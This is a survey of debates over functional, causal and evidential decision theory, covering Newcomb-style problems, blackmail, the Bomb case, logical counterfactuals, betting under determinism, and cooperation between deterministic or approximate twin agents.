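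A causal theorist can accept that nobody should lose money for believing a theory. The dispute is over what it means for a payoff to depend on a choice. Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that causal theorists will deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. If the dependence is evidential instead, EDT will often do better than FDT. MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that claiming success for FDT in the standard cases begs the question, since two-boxers think two-boxing has the higher expected utility.

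Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about dominance. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing if we hold the prediction fixed, but if we instead hold fixed the match between prediction and choice, switching to two boxes makes the agent poorer. They conclude that every theory has its own version of dominance, and that it is better to measure how much utility agents achieve in practice. But that measure isn't neutral either because, like the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?", it compares people whose boxes had different contents.

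Abram Demski offered a more exact standard in his comments on MacAskill's critique. A theory does best if its policies have the highest expected utility according to the prior probabilities that define the problem. In a game with one player, specified moves and known chances, this standard is clear and no problem is unfair. But people who think an agent should judge an act by everything she knows when she acts will reject this standard for the same reason they reject FDT. So the measure of success favours FDT, while the fairness condition itself is fairly harmless.

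### Is it a different question?

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections after the editors rejected it. He argues that FDT replaces the question a decision theory should answer, because a functional agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended an act, whereas a causal agent considers what would happen if she did it.

The two questions can have very different answers. In one example, a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you, and a single payment of $1 would silence him for good. You will never be in such a position again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because the blackmail has already happened and you can no longer choose to avoid it.

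In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. The blackmailer sends a letter only after predicting that the victim will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for a policy of paying. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even when the victim has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer made a mistake. It would recommend paying if the error rate were above 0.1%.

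Schwarz notes that the agent here evaluates "refuse" mostly by considering situations in which she never gets a letter and so never refuses anything. Describing FDT as a view about what would happen if she refused is therefore misleading. He suggests dropping that description and saying openly that the agent supposes something about FDT's output.

Defenders can accept the suggestion and still think FDT's question is the better one. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a correspondent proposed an even milder reading, that people's decision theories aren't wrong but people describe problems with good predictors incorrectly. FDT helps them describe the problem correctly, and standard methods can then solve it. A two-boxer could accept this reading only if she agreed that the prediction changes with her choice in the correct description.

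Schwarz also challenges the claim that FDT's followers do better, using a case he calls Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a happy life is worth 10 to him, a miserable life 4 and not existing 0, and let *s* be the probability that his father followed FDT. If FDT recommended having children, he would get 4. If it recommended against, he would get 10 with probability 1 − *s* and 0 otherwise. FDT therefore recommends having children whenever *s* is above 0.6, which leaves him with 4. A causal agent in his position would have no children and get 10.

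A defender of FDT can reply that the comparison is uneven, because the father follows FDT whichever theory the son follows. If the father always used his son's theory, most causal agents would never be born. This is a fair point about which kind of agent does better overall, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that the son, who already exists, has no reason to secure his own birth.

Schwarz would rather change the goals of agents who need to cooperate than change their decision theory. Twins who care about each other's prison sentences will stay silent under CDT, and a proud person will refuse to pay a blackmailer. This may be a good way to design an agent, and it could explain why evolution produced people who cooperate. But it doesn't address the original dilemma, in which each twin cares only about herself.

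Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgment about blackmail from neutral premises.

### Bomb

MacAskill tried to find a case where FDT's recommendation is too implausible to accept. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and left a note explaining that the bomb is in Left because the prediction was that she would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict her again.

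CDT and EDT recommend Right, and FDT recommends Left. Let *L* be the loss from burning to death, in dollars.

| | Expected loss, ignoring the note | Loss, given the note |
|---|---|---|
| **Take Left** | *L* × 10⁻²⁴ | *L* |
| **Take Right** | $100 | $100 |

If she ignores the note, Left is better unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks she can't reasonably ignore it. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which FDT violates: an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one.

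Demski replies that this is like condemning a sensible bet because it lost. Someone who takes Left almost never meets a bomb, and MacAskill describes only the one case in a trillion trillion where they do. Demski thinks a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that one should judge a policy over all the cases this account allows. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* compares the predictor to a criminal who encrypts a company's data only after predicting that it will pay. A company that never pays will escape nearly every attack but suffer badly on the rare occasions when the criminal predicts wrongly.

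Dai partly sided with MacAskill. He pointed out that the story doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, it takes Left, and an agent who does see one can infer that the predictor has made a mistake. UDT then recommends Right. Schmied's 2026 version removes this ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. In that version, Dai notes, the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. A selfish person might reason that if she is the simulation, she will vanish whatever she does, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utilities attach to whole histories of the world and don't single out one person in a history as "me". Dai thinks the problem is serious for human beings but not for an AI that someone could build without selfish values.

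As in counterfactual mugging, the disagreement is about whether a case she knows she isn't in should still affect her choice. For a one-off choice, MacAskill seems right that she can no longer benefit from the policy's excellent record. But his objection applies to FDT's rule against conditioning on observations, not to subjunctive dependence. An agent who conditioned on the note could take Right here and still cooperate with her twin, whose choice she hasn't seen.

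### Which function does a brain compute?

MacAskill's next objection does concern subjunctive dependence. He imagines a foreign calculator just like ours except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same abroad as it does here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers and leave negative ones unmarked, the two calculators compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill sees no fact about the machines themselves that could settle which function the foreign one computes.

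If he is right, whether a predictor computes the agent's function is also a matter of interpretation, and FDT may recommend one box or two depending on how someone reads the symbols. On a loose enough reading, some process in the US economy might happen to match the steps of the agent's reasoning, and she would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice.

*Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* responds with a version of FDT that needs no fact about which function a system really computes. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends, then looks for a way of relabelling inputs and outputs that makes her decision process match some process in the world. If she finds a likely match, she weights the gain from acting on it by her probability that the match is real. She acts on the match if it still does better than the causal act. Otherwise she keeps the causal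 act.

The two calculators match once the signs are swapped, whatever their makers intended. A resemblance between a brain and the economy is harmless unless the agent can find it, test it and benefit from it, and nobody has suggested how she could. To look for matches, she can use ordinary methods such as comparing code, feeding two programs the same unusual inputs or running randomised trials of a predictor.

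This is a good answer to the worry about notation. It also fits the formula for the shift in the twin dilemma, because Δ becomes the probability that the match is real, and the agent cooperates if Δ exceeds 0.001. But a match shows only that two processes give corresponding outputs. Supposing that both change together is a separate assumption, and a causal theorist who knows all about the match will still reject it.

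### Predicting by computation and by statistics

Most ways of predicting people don't involve running anything like their decision procedures. MacAskill suggests that Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, so a predictor could just ask where someone is from. FDT would treat this correlation like the lesion and recommend taking both boxes. It would then recommend two-boxing in most realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to accept FDT.

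MacAskill also imagines changing the case by small steps. At first, some physical process both inclines people towards one-boxing and causes money to appear in their boxes. Then an unsophisticated agent reads the process and fills the boxes accordingly. Gradually this agent becomes a full predictor who models people's reasoning. At some point FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much.

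Demski accepts two-boxing against weak predictors. He adds that any theory that maximises expected utility can switch its recommendation after a tiny change when two options are nearly equal in value. Uncertainty also makes the switch less abrupt. If *d* is the agent's probability that a 99% accurate predictor models her reasoning instead of relying on statistics, then Δ is 0.98*d*. FDT recommends one box if *d* is above about 0.00102, so even a 1% chance that the predictor models her reasoning is enough.

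This doesn't fully answer MacAskill, who could stipulate that the agent knows exactly how the predictor works. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts that the recommendation will then vary from case to case. She should take both boxes if the predictor goes by nationality, since no choice of hers is connected with where she was born. She should usually still take both if the predictor is a shrewd human with good instincts, but only one if the predictor actually simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, she should take one box inside it and both outside it.

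These recommendations are close to Neal's, though he reaches his by causal reasoning. The line between the methods is therefore less arbitrary than MacAskill suggests. But it means that under FDT a good record of prediction is not by itself a reason to take one box, and people who find one-boxing attractive because of the record should prefer EDT. FDT also has difficulty with a copy or a model that only roughly resembles the agent, and Soares and Levinstein list a measure of similarity between algorithms among the things the theory still needs.

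### Supposing something impossible

They also list a theory of logical counterfactuals, because FDT has the agent suppose outputs that her function can't return.

Schwarz gives three reasons for doubting that she can do this. First, when mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof that there is no largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If the agent reasons this way, she can conclude that two-boxing would leave the second box empty, full or containing a round square. Second, her probabilities become incoherent if she remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem of Joyce's that, in Schwarz's view, requires coherent probabilities. Third, it is unclear whether FDT's outputs for other problems would stay the same if its output for this one were different.

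MacAskill adds that the laws of physics depend on mathematics, so the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 might contain no atoms. He calls FDT a promissory note.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and an agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change with her output. Their formula avoids the general problem by taking the graph G as an input. Demski points out that CDT also takes its causal graph as given. But Yudkowsky and Soares themselves observe that Pearl has explained how to learn causes from observation and experiment, while nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence.

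Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose anything impossible. She could suppose that she is the kind of agent who cooperates, which is true of some people and false of others. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which she imagines using a different decision function. They rejected it because she would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts her real function gets the new function's output, which is the same impossible supposition. Their objection is convincing for a twin, because if the agent supposes only that she is a different kind of person, she has no reason to suppose that the twin is different too.

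### Operationalizing the logical do-operator

*Operationalizing FDT*, a 2026 forum post, tries to explain what setting a logical variable involves and where the logical graph comes from. It begins with Parfit's hitchhiker, where rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. In the graph, one arrow runs from "my algorithm pays" to "the driver rescues me", and another runs from "the driver rescues me" to "I am in town".

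With ordinary causes, an agent can't have observed anything downstream of her act, because it lies in the future. The hitchhiker at the cash machine has observed something downstream of her algorithm's output, namely that she is in town. So the logical do-operator needs a rule for known downstream facts, as well as a rule for the arrows that lead into the choice. Two rules with two settings each give four options:

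| | Keep known downstream facts | Forget known downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut incoming arrows** | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| **Keep incoming arrows** | Doesn't pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

If she takes into account that she is in town, paying only costs her 1. If she leaves that fact out, she gets 1,000 − 1 = 999 when she supposes that her algorithm pays, and 0 when she supposes that it doesn't. Cutting the incoming arrows makes no difference in this case.

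Whether an agent cuts the arrows into her decision matters in a logical version of XOR blackmail. She finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. She also finds that burning the money isn't logically upstream of her death. If she forgets downstream facts but keeps the incoming arrows, burning the money is still good news, because it implies she won't die soon, so she burns it. If she also cuts the arrows, she keeps the $10. The post's author is unsure which is right and doubts that an agent could ever be in this situation.

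Another option worth considering is to cut the arrows but keep the downstream facts. An agent who did this could cooperate with an unseen twin and take Right in Bomb, so the option should suit anyone who accepts logical dependence but agrees with MacAskill about the note. However, the agent would be left in the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

The post uses a method from the study of ordinary causes to find the arrows. Two facts are conditionally independent given a third if someone who already knows the third gets no further information about one of the two by learning the other. Patterns of conditional independence can show which way an arrow points. In Newcomb's problem, an observer who learns only that the predictor made a mistake learns nothing about the agent's choice. If she also knows that the forecast was "one box", she can infer that the agent takes two. The choice and the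 mistake are therefore independent until she learns the forecast, as one would expect if arrows run from both of them to the forecast rather than from the forecast to them.

The method requires the agent to be uncertain about a mathematical fact, so it doesn't apply directly to facts she already knows. For these, the post suggests going back to a state in which she didn't yet know the fact. One way would be to use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them step by step. Another proposal, which would work even for known facts, is to call two facts dependent if the shortest arguments for them share structure, so that a proof of one helps with a proof of the other. A commenter objected that this second approach could detect only positive dependence, because having one proof never makes another harder to find.

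In the resulting procedure, the agent still starts from intuition, writing down her best guess about which logical facts cause which. She checks the guess against the patterns of independence and revises it until they fit. She then forgets any observations downstream of her choice, cuts the arrows leading into it and supposes each output in turn. The author acknowledges that a proper theory would not need the initial guess. Several graphs can fit the same pattern of independence, and the author hopes that real cases are rich enough to rule out the wrong ones.

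Under the recipe, she must also never update on observations, to avoid double counting. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a woman wakes once, after heads, or twice, after tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. The self-indication assumption makes tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes. If she also credits her decision to bet with the winnings from both wakings, she will accept odds of 4 to 1 on tails, when the correct odds are 2 to 1. Refusing to update fixes the odds, but it also makes her ignore the note in Bomb. The author calls this incompatibility with updating very unfortunate.

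Patterns of independence can't show which variable an agent should regard as her choice, so even a perfect method for finding a graph's arrows would leave that question open. In the twin dilemma, a causal theorist and a functional theorist can draw the same graph and still set different variables in it.

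## Causing an outcome and making a difference to it, 2013 to 2025

A woman wants a window broken and doesn't care who breaks it. Her neighbour has just thrown a rock that is on course to break it. If she throws one too, which takes a little effort, her rock will knock his aside and go through the glass. Her throw would cause the window to break, but the window will break whatever she does, so she has no reason to throw.

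This example, from Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), is a case of overdetermination, in which more than one thing is enough to produce an outcome. Gallow uses it to separate two relations that people often describe with the word "cause". Token causation holds between particular events. Causal influence is a relation in which whether or how one thing happens affects whether or how another does. If the woman throws, her throw is a token cause of the window's breaking, but whether she throws has no influence on whether it breaks.

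Gallow connects token causation with responsibility and influence with control. In the window example, the thrower is to blame for the damage and should pay for the repair, even though she had no control over whether the window broke. The difference-making test concerns influence, which is very nearly what Lewis called causal dependence.

Kment describes a similar case in which pressing either of two buttons today will improve the world tomorrow. You know that Mary will press hers this evening. If you press yours first, your press will cause the improvement and hers will do nothing. Kment concludes that pressing is no better than not pressing, because the world will improve either way. This conclusion can be reconciled with Gunnemyr and Touborg's example, in which both engineers seem to have a reason to shut down the reactor. An engineer usually can't be sure that her colleague will press,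 so she has some chance of making the difference. If she were certain, it would be much less clear that she had a reason to press.

### Was causal decision theory always about influence?

Philosophers have tried for decades to define token causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, but cases like the window are counterexamples to the simple definitions. In 2013, Christopher Hitchcock explained why these cases don't refute several versions of CDT that also rely on what would happen otherwise. Someone deciding what to do needs to know what depends on her choice, and she can know this without knowing which event would count as the cause.

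Hedden concludes, more radically, that philosophers should replace CDT with counterfactual decision theory, which evaluates an act by what would probably happen if the agent did it. According to Hedden, what would happen if an agent did an act differs from what the act would cause in three kinds of case. In cases of overdetermination, an act can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. In cases of constitution, an act can itself be a good outcome instead of causing one. And under determinism, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different if the agent had acted differently, though she can't cause a difference in either.

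Gallow replies that CDT was a counterfactual theory from the start. Nearly all its founders used counterfactuals in their formulas, and even Skyrms, who distrusted them, accepted a counterfactual version of his theory. Lewis and Joyce preferred the word "causal" partly because it let people who analysed influence in other ways accept the same theory. Gallow admits the founders sometimes wrote carelessly. Lewis, for example, began his 1981 paper by discussing acts that tend to "cause good results", which sounds like token causation.

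Gallow is persuasive on the history. Hedden accepts that every existing version of CDT tells the woman not to throw, so in the window case the two disagree only about what to call the theory and how to explain its advice. But the case shows that "do whatever has the best effects" is a poor summary of CDT, since breaking the window would be a good effect of throwing.

### When the act is part of the outcome

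Hedden's second kind of case is a problem for anyone who thinks that an act's value lies only in what it causes. Suppose a woman has an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or sit at home. She likes walking, and she prefers cake to jello for dessert. Someone has already made the dessert, so her choice doesn't affect which she gets. The walk is good in itself, but no act causes itself, so a theory that counted only effects would give her no reason to go.

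Gallow shows that Lewis's formula doesn't make this mistake, because it assigns values to combinations of an act and a state of the world. Suppose cake and jello are equally likely, and the values are:

| | Cake | Jello |
|---|---|---|
| **Walk** | 4 | 2 |
| **Sit** | 2 | 0 |

EU(walk) = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3

EU(sit) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

Walking is better by 2, and the whole difference comes from the walk itself. The difference-making test gives the same answer as long as the outcome includes the act. If the outcome excluded the act, the test would assign no value to anything people do for its own sake.

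### Betting on one's own choice

Determinism is harder for CDT to handle. It is the view that the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens at other times. Suppose an agent is almost certain that determinism is true and must choose between two bets on Q, the statement that the initial state of the universe and the laws together entail that she takes bet A. Bet A costs $10, bet B costs $1, and each pays $11 if Q is true.

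| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet A** | +$1 | −$10 |
| **Bet B** | +$10 | −$1 |

Bet B is $9 better in both columns. But if she takes bet A, Q is almost certainly true and she wins $1, whereas if she takes bet B, Q is false and she loses $1. She can never win the $10, because she cannot take bet B when the past and the laws entail that she takes bet A. Gallow has an all-knowing deity settle the bets because, if a human bookmaker worked out whether Q was true by watching her choose, the payment would be an ordinary effect of her choice.

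Hedden argues that CDT recommends bet B. The agent can't influence the initial state or the laws, so it seems that she can't influence Q, and B is then better whether or not Q is true. Gallow replies that a person can influence a combination of two things without influencing either one. Suppose she can prepare two photons in one of two ways before they reach a filter. With either method, each photon has a 50% chance of passing through the filter, but the chance that both pass is 41% with one method and 9% with the other.

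What CDT recommends therefore depends on what would have been different if she had taken the other bet.

**A small violation of the laws.** Lewis held that history would have been the same until shortly before her choice. A tiny, local event that breaks the actual laws would then have led her to choose differently. Suppose she in fact takes bet B. If she had taken A, it would have been because of such an event, so the laws would not have entailed her choice. Q would have been false, and she would have lost $10. If she in fact takes A, she wins $1. Let *p* be her probability that she will take A. Then:

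EU(A) = *p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $10 = $11*p* − $10

EU(B) = −$1

On this view, A is better only if *p* is more than 9/11, or about 82%. If she expects to take B, then under CDT she should take B, which loses her a dollar.

**A slightly different past.** Other philosophers think that the laws would still have held, and that the initial state of the universe would have differed in microscopic ways with no visible effect until about the time of her choice. On this view, if she took A, the past and the laws would entail that she did, so she would win $1. CDT then recommends A, however likely she thinks she is to take it.

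In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara repeats an example that Cian Dorr used to argue for this second view. Frank has spent his career defending a law of nature that is true. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have had an exception, and Frank would have spent his career defending a mistake. That is hard to believe, but it is also strange to say that the early universe would have been different if someone had given him the water.

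Gallow argues that when the counterfactuals are about influence, the agent should hold both the laws and the initial state fixed, because she influences neither. This agrees with common sense about what people can influence. But under determinism, no possible history has the same past, the same laws and a different choice, so it is harder to describe what the agent is imagining when she supposes that she chooses differently.

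Either of the first two views can give the wrong answer if the bet is reworded. In Arif Ahmed's version, Q refers specifically to the actual laws. If the past is fixed and only the laws could have been different, her choice has no influence on whether the actual past and those laws entail that she takes bet A. Bet B is then better by $9 whatever she expects to do, though she is almost certain to lose a dollar by taking it. In Kment's version, the bet instead refers to the actual state of the universe yesterday and leaves the laws open. People who think the past would have been different then get the wrong answer, because they hold the laws fixed and the bet already specifies the past.

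### Five responses

Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong. He thinks the agent clearly should take A, the bet she expects to win. He defends EDT, which recommends A because taking it is excellent evidence that she will gain a dollar, while taking B is excellent evidence that she will lose one.

Adam Elga turned the problem into an impossibility proof, which Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out. An agent is confident in a deterministic theory D. H is the exact set of initial conditions under which D entails that she raises her hand. In the first problem, raising her hand is a bet that D is true, and keeping it down is a bet for the same prize that D is false. In the second problem, she gets a large prize if H is true whatever she does, and a small one for keeping her hand down. CDT recommends keeping it down, as it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Sensible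 people bet on D in the first problem, but no single rule of supposition gives both results:

1. If keeping her hand down is better however small the extra prize is, H must be at least as probable on the supposition that she keeps it down as on the supposition that she raises it.
2. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true. On that supposition, D is therefore no more probable than H.
3. If she keeps her hand down and H is true, D must be false. On that supposition, "D is false" is therefore at least as probable as H.
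4. So "D is true", supposing that she raises her hand, is no more probable than "D is false", supposing that she keeps it down. Betting on D is then no better than betting against it.

Elga thinks this puts people sympathetic to CDT under some pressure to accept the losing bet on the past, because the argument for accepting it has the same form as the argument for taking two boxes.

Fusco replies that the agent need not use the same probabilities in both problems by the time she acts. The prizes affect what she expects to do, which in turn affects what she believes about the initial conditions. She can therefore start both problems with the same beliefs and correctly make different choices. If she faces both at once, she should add the payoffs. When the small prize is $1,000 and the bet on D pays $100, she should keep her hand down, but if the bet pays $2,000, she may raise it. This answers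 the proof, though it means what she should do can depend on what she expects to do. Fusco also takes no position on whether the past or the laws would have been different.

Kment keeps the idea that causation determines what to hold fixed but gives up the usual formula. On his view, an agent should hold fixed every fact that she thinks her decision doesn't affect. In Ahmed's case, one such fact is that the laws allow her to take A only if the past entails it, so she can be sure that A wins. Kment concludes that she should follow EDT assuming that facts outside her influence determine her choice, and CDT assuming that they don't. She should then average the two evaluations, weighting each by how probable she thinks its assumption is.

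McNamara argues that what people hold fixed depends on which question matters in the situation. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so the agent should hold the contents fixed and take both boxes. In the bet on the past, two questions matter: what the past was like, and whether the laws are what the agent thinks they are. She can't hold both answers fixed while supposing a different choice, so on McNamara's theory she holds neither fixed and, as in EDT, should take the winning bet. It is hard to decide which questions matter. An agent who held fixed the answer to "Was the predictor right?" would take one box, but McNamara excludes that question because the agent's choice can make the predictor wrong.

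### Carlsmith's deterministic twin

Carlsmith argues against CDT with a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma in which a deterministic AI system plays against its perfect copy. Suppose the two are in separate rooms, each with a whiteboard. If the system wants some words to appear on its copy's board, it only has to write them on its own. If someone offers it ten million dollars to make the two boards different, it will fail however hard it tries.

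Carlsmith concludes that she controls what the twin writes, in a sense that doesn't require causing it. He connects this with compatibilism, the view that people can choose freely even if determinism is true. The question of what her program would do on Friday already had an answer on Monday. If she is still free to choose on Friday, she is also, in a sense, free to choose what that answer was. Her choice doesn't change the answer, but if the engineer kept an untouched copy of the program from Monday and ran it after she chose, it would do whatever she had done.

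Carlsmith also objects to the numbers CDT uses. If the agent is 99% confident that her twin will defect, CDT values cooperating at only $10,000. But she knows that if she cooperates, she will get the full million. He adds that his argument doesn't depend on what she would have committed herself to, since she could make the argument just as well after the copying as before.

A causal theorist can agree that the boards will always match and still deny that the twin would have written something different if the agent had.

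### Would a slightly different past change the twin?

The analysis from here on is the author's own and applies the three views about determinism to Carlsmith's case. Suppose both twins in fact defect, and consider what would have happened if the agent had cooperated.

If the laws of nature had been broken, the smallest violation would have been in her own machine just before she chose. Nothing in the other room would have had to change, so the twin would still have defected.

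A slightly different past could have changed the state of the agent's machine just before she chose without changing her twin, even though both machines would still have obeyed the laws and run the same program. A cosmic ray that in fact missed her machine's memory could have hit it on Friday and flipped the digit that recorded her choice. That would have required only a microscopic difference in the distant past, and it would not have affected the twin. Similarly, a tiny disturbance in one human twin's brain need not occur in the other's.

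The twin would also have changed only if the difference were in something they shared, such as the program the engineer copied on Monday. This is close to the supposition in S. A. Barnett's policy-based theory. But it departs further from what actually happened, because somebody would have had to write different code. A rule that keeps the visible past as it was will favour the cosmic ray.

| What would have been different | Twin's choice | Shift (Δ) | Best choice |
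|---|---|---|---|
| The laws, briefly, in the agent's machine | Stays the same | 0 | Defect |
| The microscopic past, affecting only her machine | Stays the same | 0 | Defect |
| Neither the laws nor the past | Stays the same | 0 | Defect |
| The program, before the engineer copied it | Changes with hers | 1 | Cooperate |

Determinism alone therefore doesn't show that the twin's choice changes with the agent's. However, an agent who is deliberating doesn't want to know what would happen if a cosmic ray hit her. In that case her machine would have malfunctioned, and she would not have reasoned her way to cooperating. This is a good reason to hold fixed that both machines work properly. But the following three statements can't all be true:

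- Both machines correctly run the same program on the same input.
- The twin defects.
- The agent cooperates.

To suppose that she cooperates, she has to give up one of the other two statements. She has no causal influence over her twin's choice, over which program the engineer copied on Monday, or over whether the hardware works. A rule that holds fixed whatever she can't influence would therefore keep both statements, so it can't determine which one to give up. A causal theorist gives up the first, and Carlsmith the second.

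The causal theorist could reply that the agent does influence whether the two choices match, because they would no longer match if she cooperated. This reply is reasonable for a fallible predictor but less convincing for an exact copy. Suppose each twin can write only "up" or "down", and the agent will win ten million dollars if the words differ. Let *u* be her probability that the twin writes "up". With the twin's word held fixed, writing "down" is worth *u* × $10,000,000 and writing "up" is worth (1 − *u*) × $10,000,000. At least one of these is $5,000,000 or more, although she knows she will win nothing.

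This counts strongly against holding the twin's choice fixed when the copy is exact. It doesn't show that logical dependence is the right replacement, because EDT also values both words at zero.

Some of the five responses have clear implications for the twin dilemma. Fusco's theory keeps the probability of the twin's choice the same under both suppositions, so it recommends defecting. Kment's theory recommends cooperating if the agent is certain that facts outside her influence determine her choice. If she isn't certain, let *g* be her probability that they do. Suppose the twin is sure to match her in that case. Then:

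Value of cooperating − value of defecting = *g* × $999,000 − (1 − *g*) × $1,000 = *g* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

She should therefore cooperate if *g* is more than 0.001, the same threshold as for Δ.

McNamara's theory could support either choice if the agent assigns some probability to a hardware fault. If the only question that matters is what the twin will do, she should defect. If it also matters whether both machines are correctly running the same program, the case is like the bet on the past, and she should cooperate. McNamara excludes a similar question, "Was the predictor right?", but there is less reason to exclude this one, because the agent's choice on Friday can't influence which program the engineer copied or whether the hardware works.

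## Limited agents and imperfect copies, 2022 to 2026

Carlsmith's case needs an exact copy that receives exactly the same input, and few agents have one. Two people who accept the same decision theory will estimate probabilities differently, and two programs that follow it may search for different lengths of time or round their numbers differently. They are also bounded agents, with too little time and computing power to work out every consequence of what they know. A bounded agent can only approximate UDT, because following it exactly would require using the agent's prior beliefs to compare every possible policy.

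### Two approximations of one ideal

Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that approximation can stop followers of FDT from cooperating. Kollin compares two versions of UDT. In the first, the agent intervenes on her program's output with the logical do-operator, as in FDT. In the second, she conditions on the output, treating it as news about mathematics. Let Δ be the shift in the twin's probability of cooperating. Against an exact copy, Δ is 1 in both versions.

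Suppose instead that each twin tries to do what ideal UDT would recommend but succeeds only some of the time, depending on things like computing power. In the graph, arrows run from the ideal recommendation to each twin's approximation of it, and from each approximation to that twin's act. No arrow connects the two approximations.

When the agent intervenes on her own approximation, she cuts the arrow from the ideal, and the other approximation stays the same. Δ is 0, so she defects. When she conditions, her output is evidence about what the ideal recommends, and therefore about what the other approximation will output, so Δ is above 0. The graph has the same shape as that of the agent whom an engineer copied on Sunday, but the common source is a mathematical fact instead of a design.

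Soares and Levinstein wrote that an agent should cooperate with a twin who runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm, but Kollin finds no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough. Intervention does work if the second program approximates the first program rather than the ideal one. A predictor's rough model of the agent's own reasoning depends on that reasoning, so the agent should still take one box.

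Kollin compares FDT to an odd version of CDT, held by someone who believes that anything physically identical to her is her. She would cooperate with a perfect duplicate. But if the duplicate's room were a slightly different colour, the two would no longer be identical, and she would defect. Kollin thinks FDT's cooperation is similarly fragile, though somewhat less so because two algorithms can match even when the machines running them differ.

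### How accurate the approximations must be

Kollin gives no figures, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose the agent begins with even odds on whether the ideal recommends cooperating. Each approximation follows the ideal with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The two outputs match if both approximations are right or both are wrong, so:

Probability of a match = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

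Δ = 2 × [*a*² + (1 − *a*)²] − 1 = (2*a* − 1)²

| Accuracy of each approximation (*a*) | Probability of a match | Shift (Δ) | Cooperating minus defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.516 | 0.5005 | 0.001 | about $0 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.04 | $39,000 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.25 | $249,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.64 | $639,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $999,000 |

An agent who conditions will therefore cooperate even if both approximations are only slightly better than a coin toss, largely because the million is so much bigger than the thousand. A dilemma might instead pay 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Cooperating is then worth 2Δ − 1 more than defecting, so the agent will cooperate only if Δ exceeds 0.5, which requires *a* to exceed about 0.854.

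The evidence also disappears if the agent has worked out for certain what the ideal recommends, because she then learns nothing more about it, or about the other twin, from her own output. With *a* at 0.9, Δ falls from 0.64 at even odds to about 0.07 if she is 99% sure that the ideal recommends cooperating, and to about 0.0007 if she is 99.99% sure. In the last case she defects, even with a million dollars at stake. Kollin's conclusion allows for this, since it covers only cases where nothing the agent knows removes the correlation. But this is awkward for anyone who hopes to cooperate by conditioning, because the surer the agent is that the ideal theory favours cooperation, the less reason she has to cooperate.

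An agent with very little computing power might miss the correlation altogether. Kollin suggests that CDT may be a way to approximate EDT with less computation, since working out every correlation takes a lot of computing and an act's causal effects usually matter most. Two evidential agents who used this approximation would both defect.

### Can logical intervention be repaired?

A defender of FDT can point out that the twins might be running the same approximation. Under logical intervention, Δ is the probability that they are, and in the million-dollar dilemma it only has to exceed 0.001. Kollin replies that there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and that the slightest difference between two of them prevents cooperation. This reply is convincing for programs that people designed independently, but less so for two systems built from the same software, whose chance of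 matching could easily be above one in a thousand.

The twins might also follow the ideal exactly in simple problems, including this one, and approximate it only in hard ones. Kollin treats a decision rule as a table of what to do in every situation, so the twins would have to agree on exactly which situations count as simple. If one twin counted even one more situation as simple, their acts would depend on two different logical facts. This requirement seems too strict, because Yudkowsky and Soares's formula sets the output for one set of inputs, not for the whole table. However, those inputs include the agent's probabilities, and two bounded agents will seldom have exactly the same probabilities.

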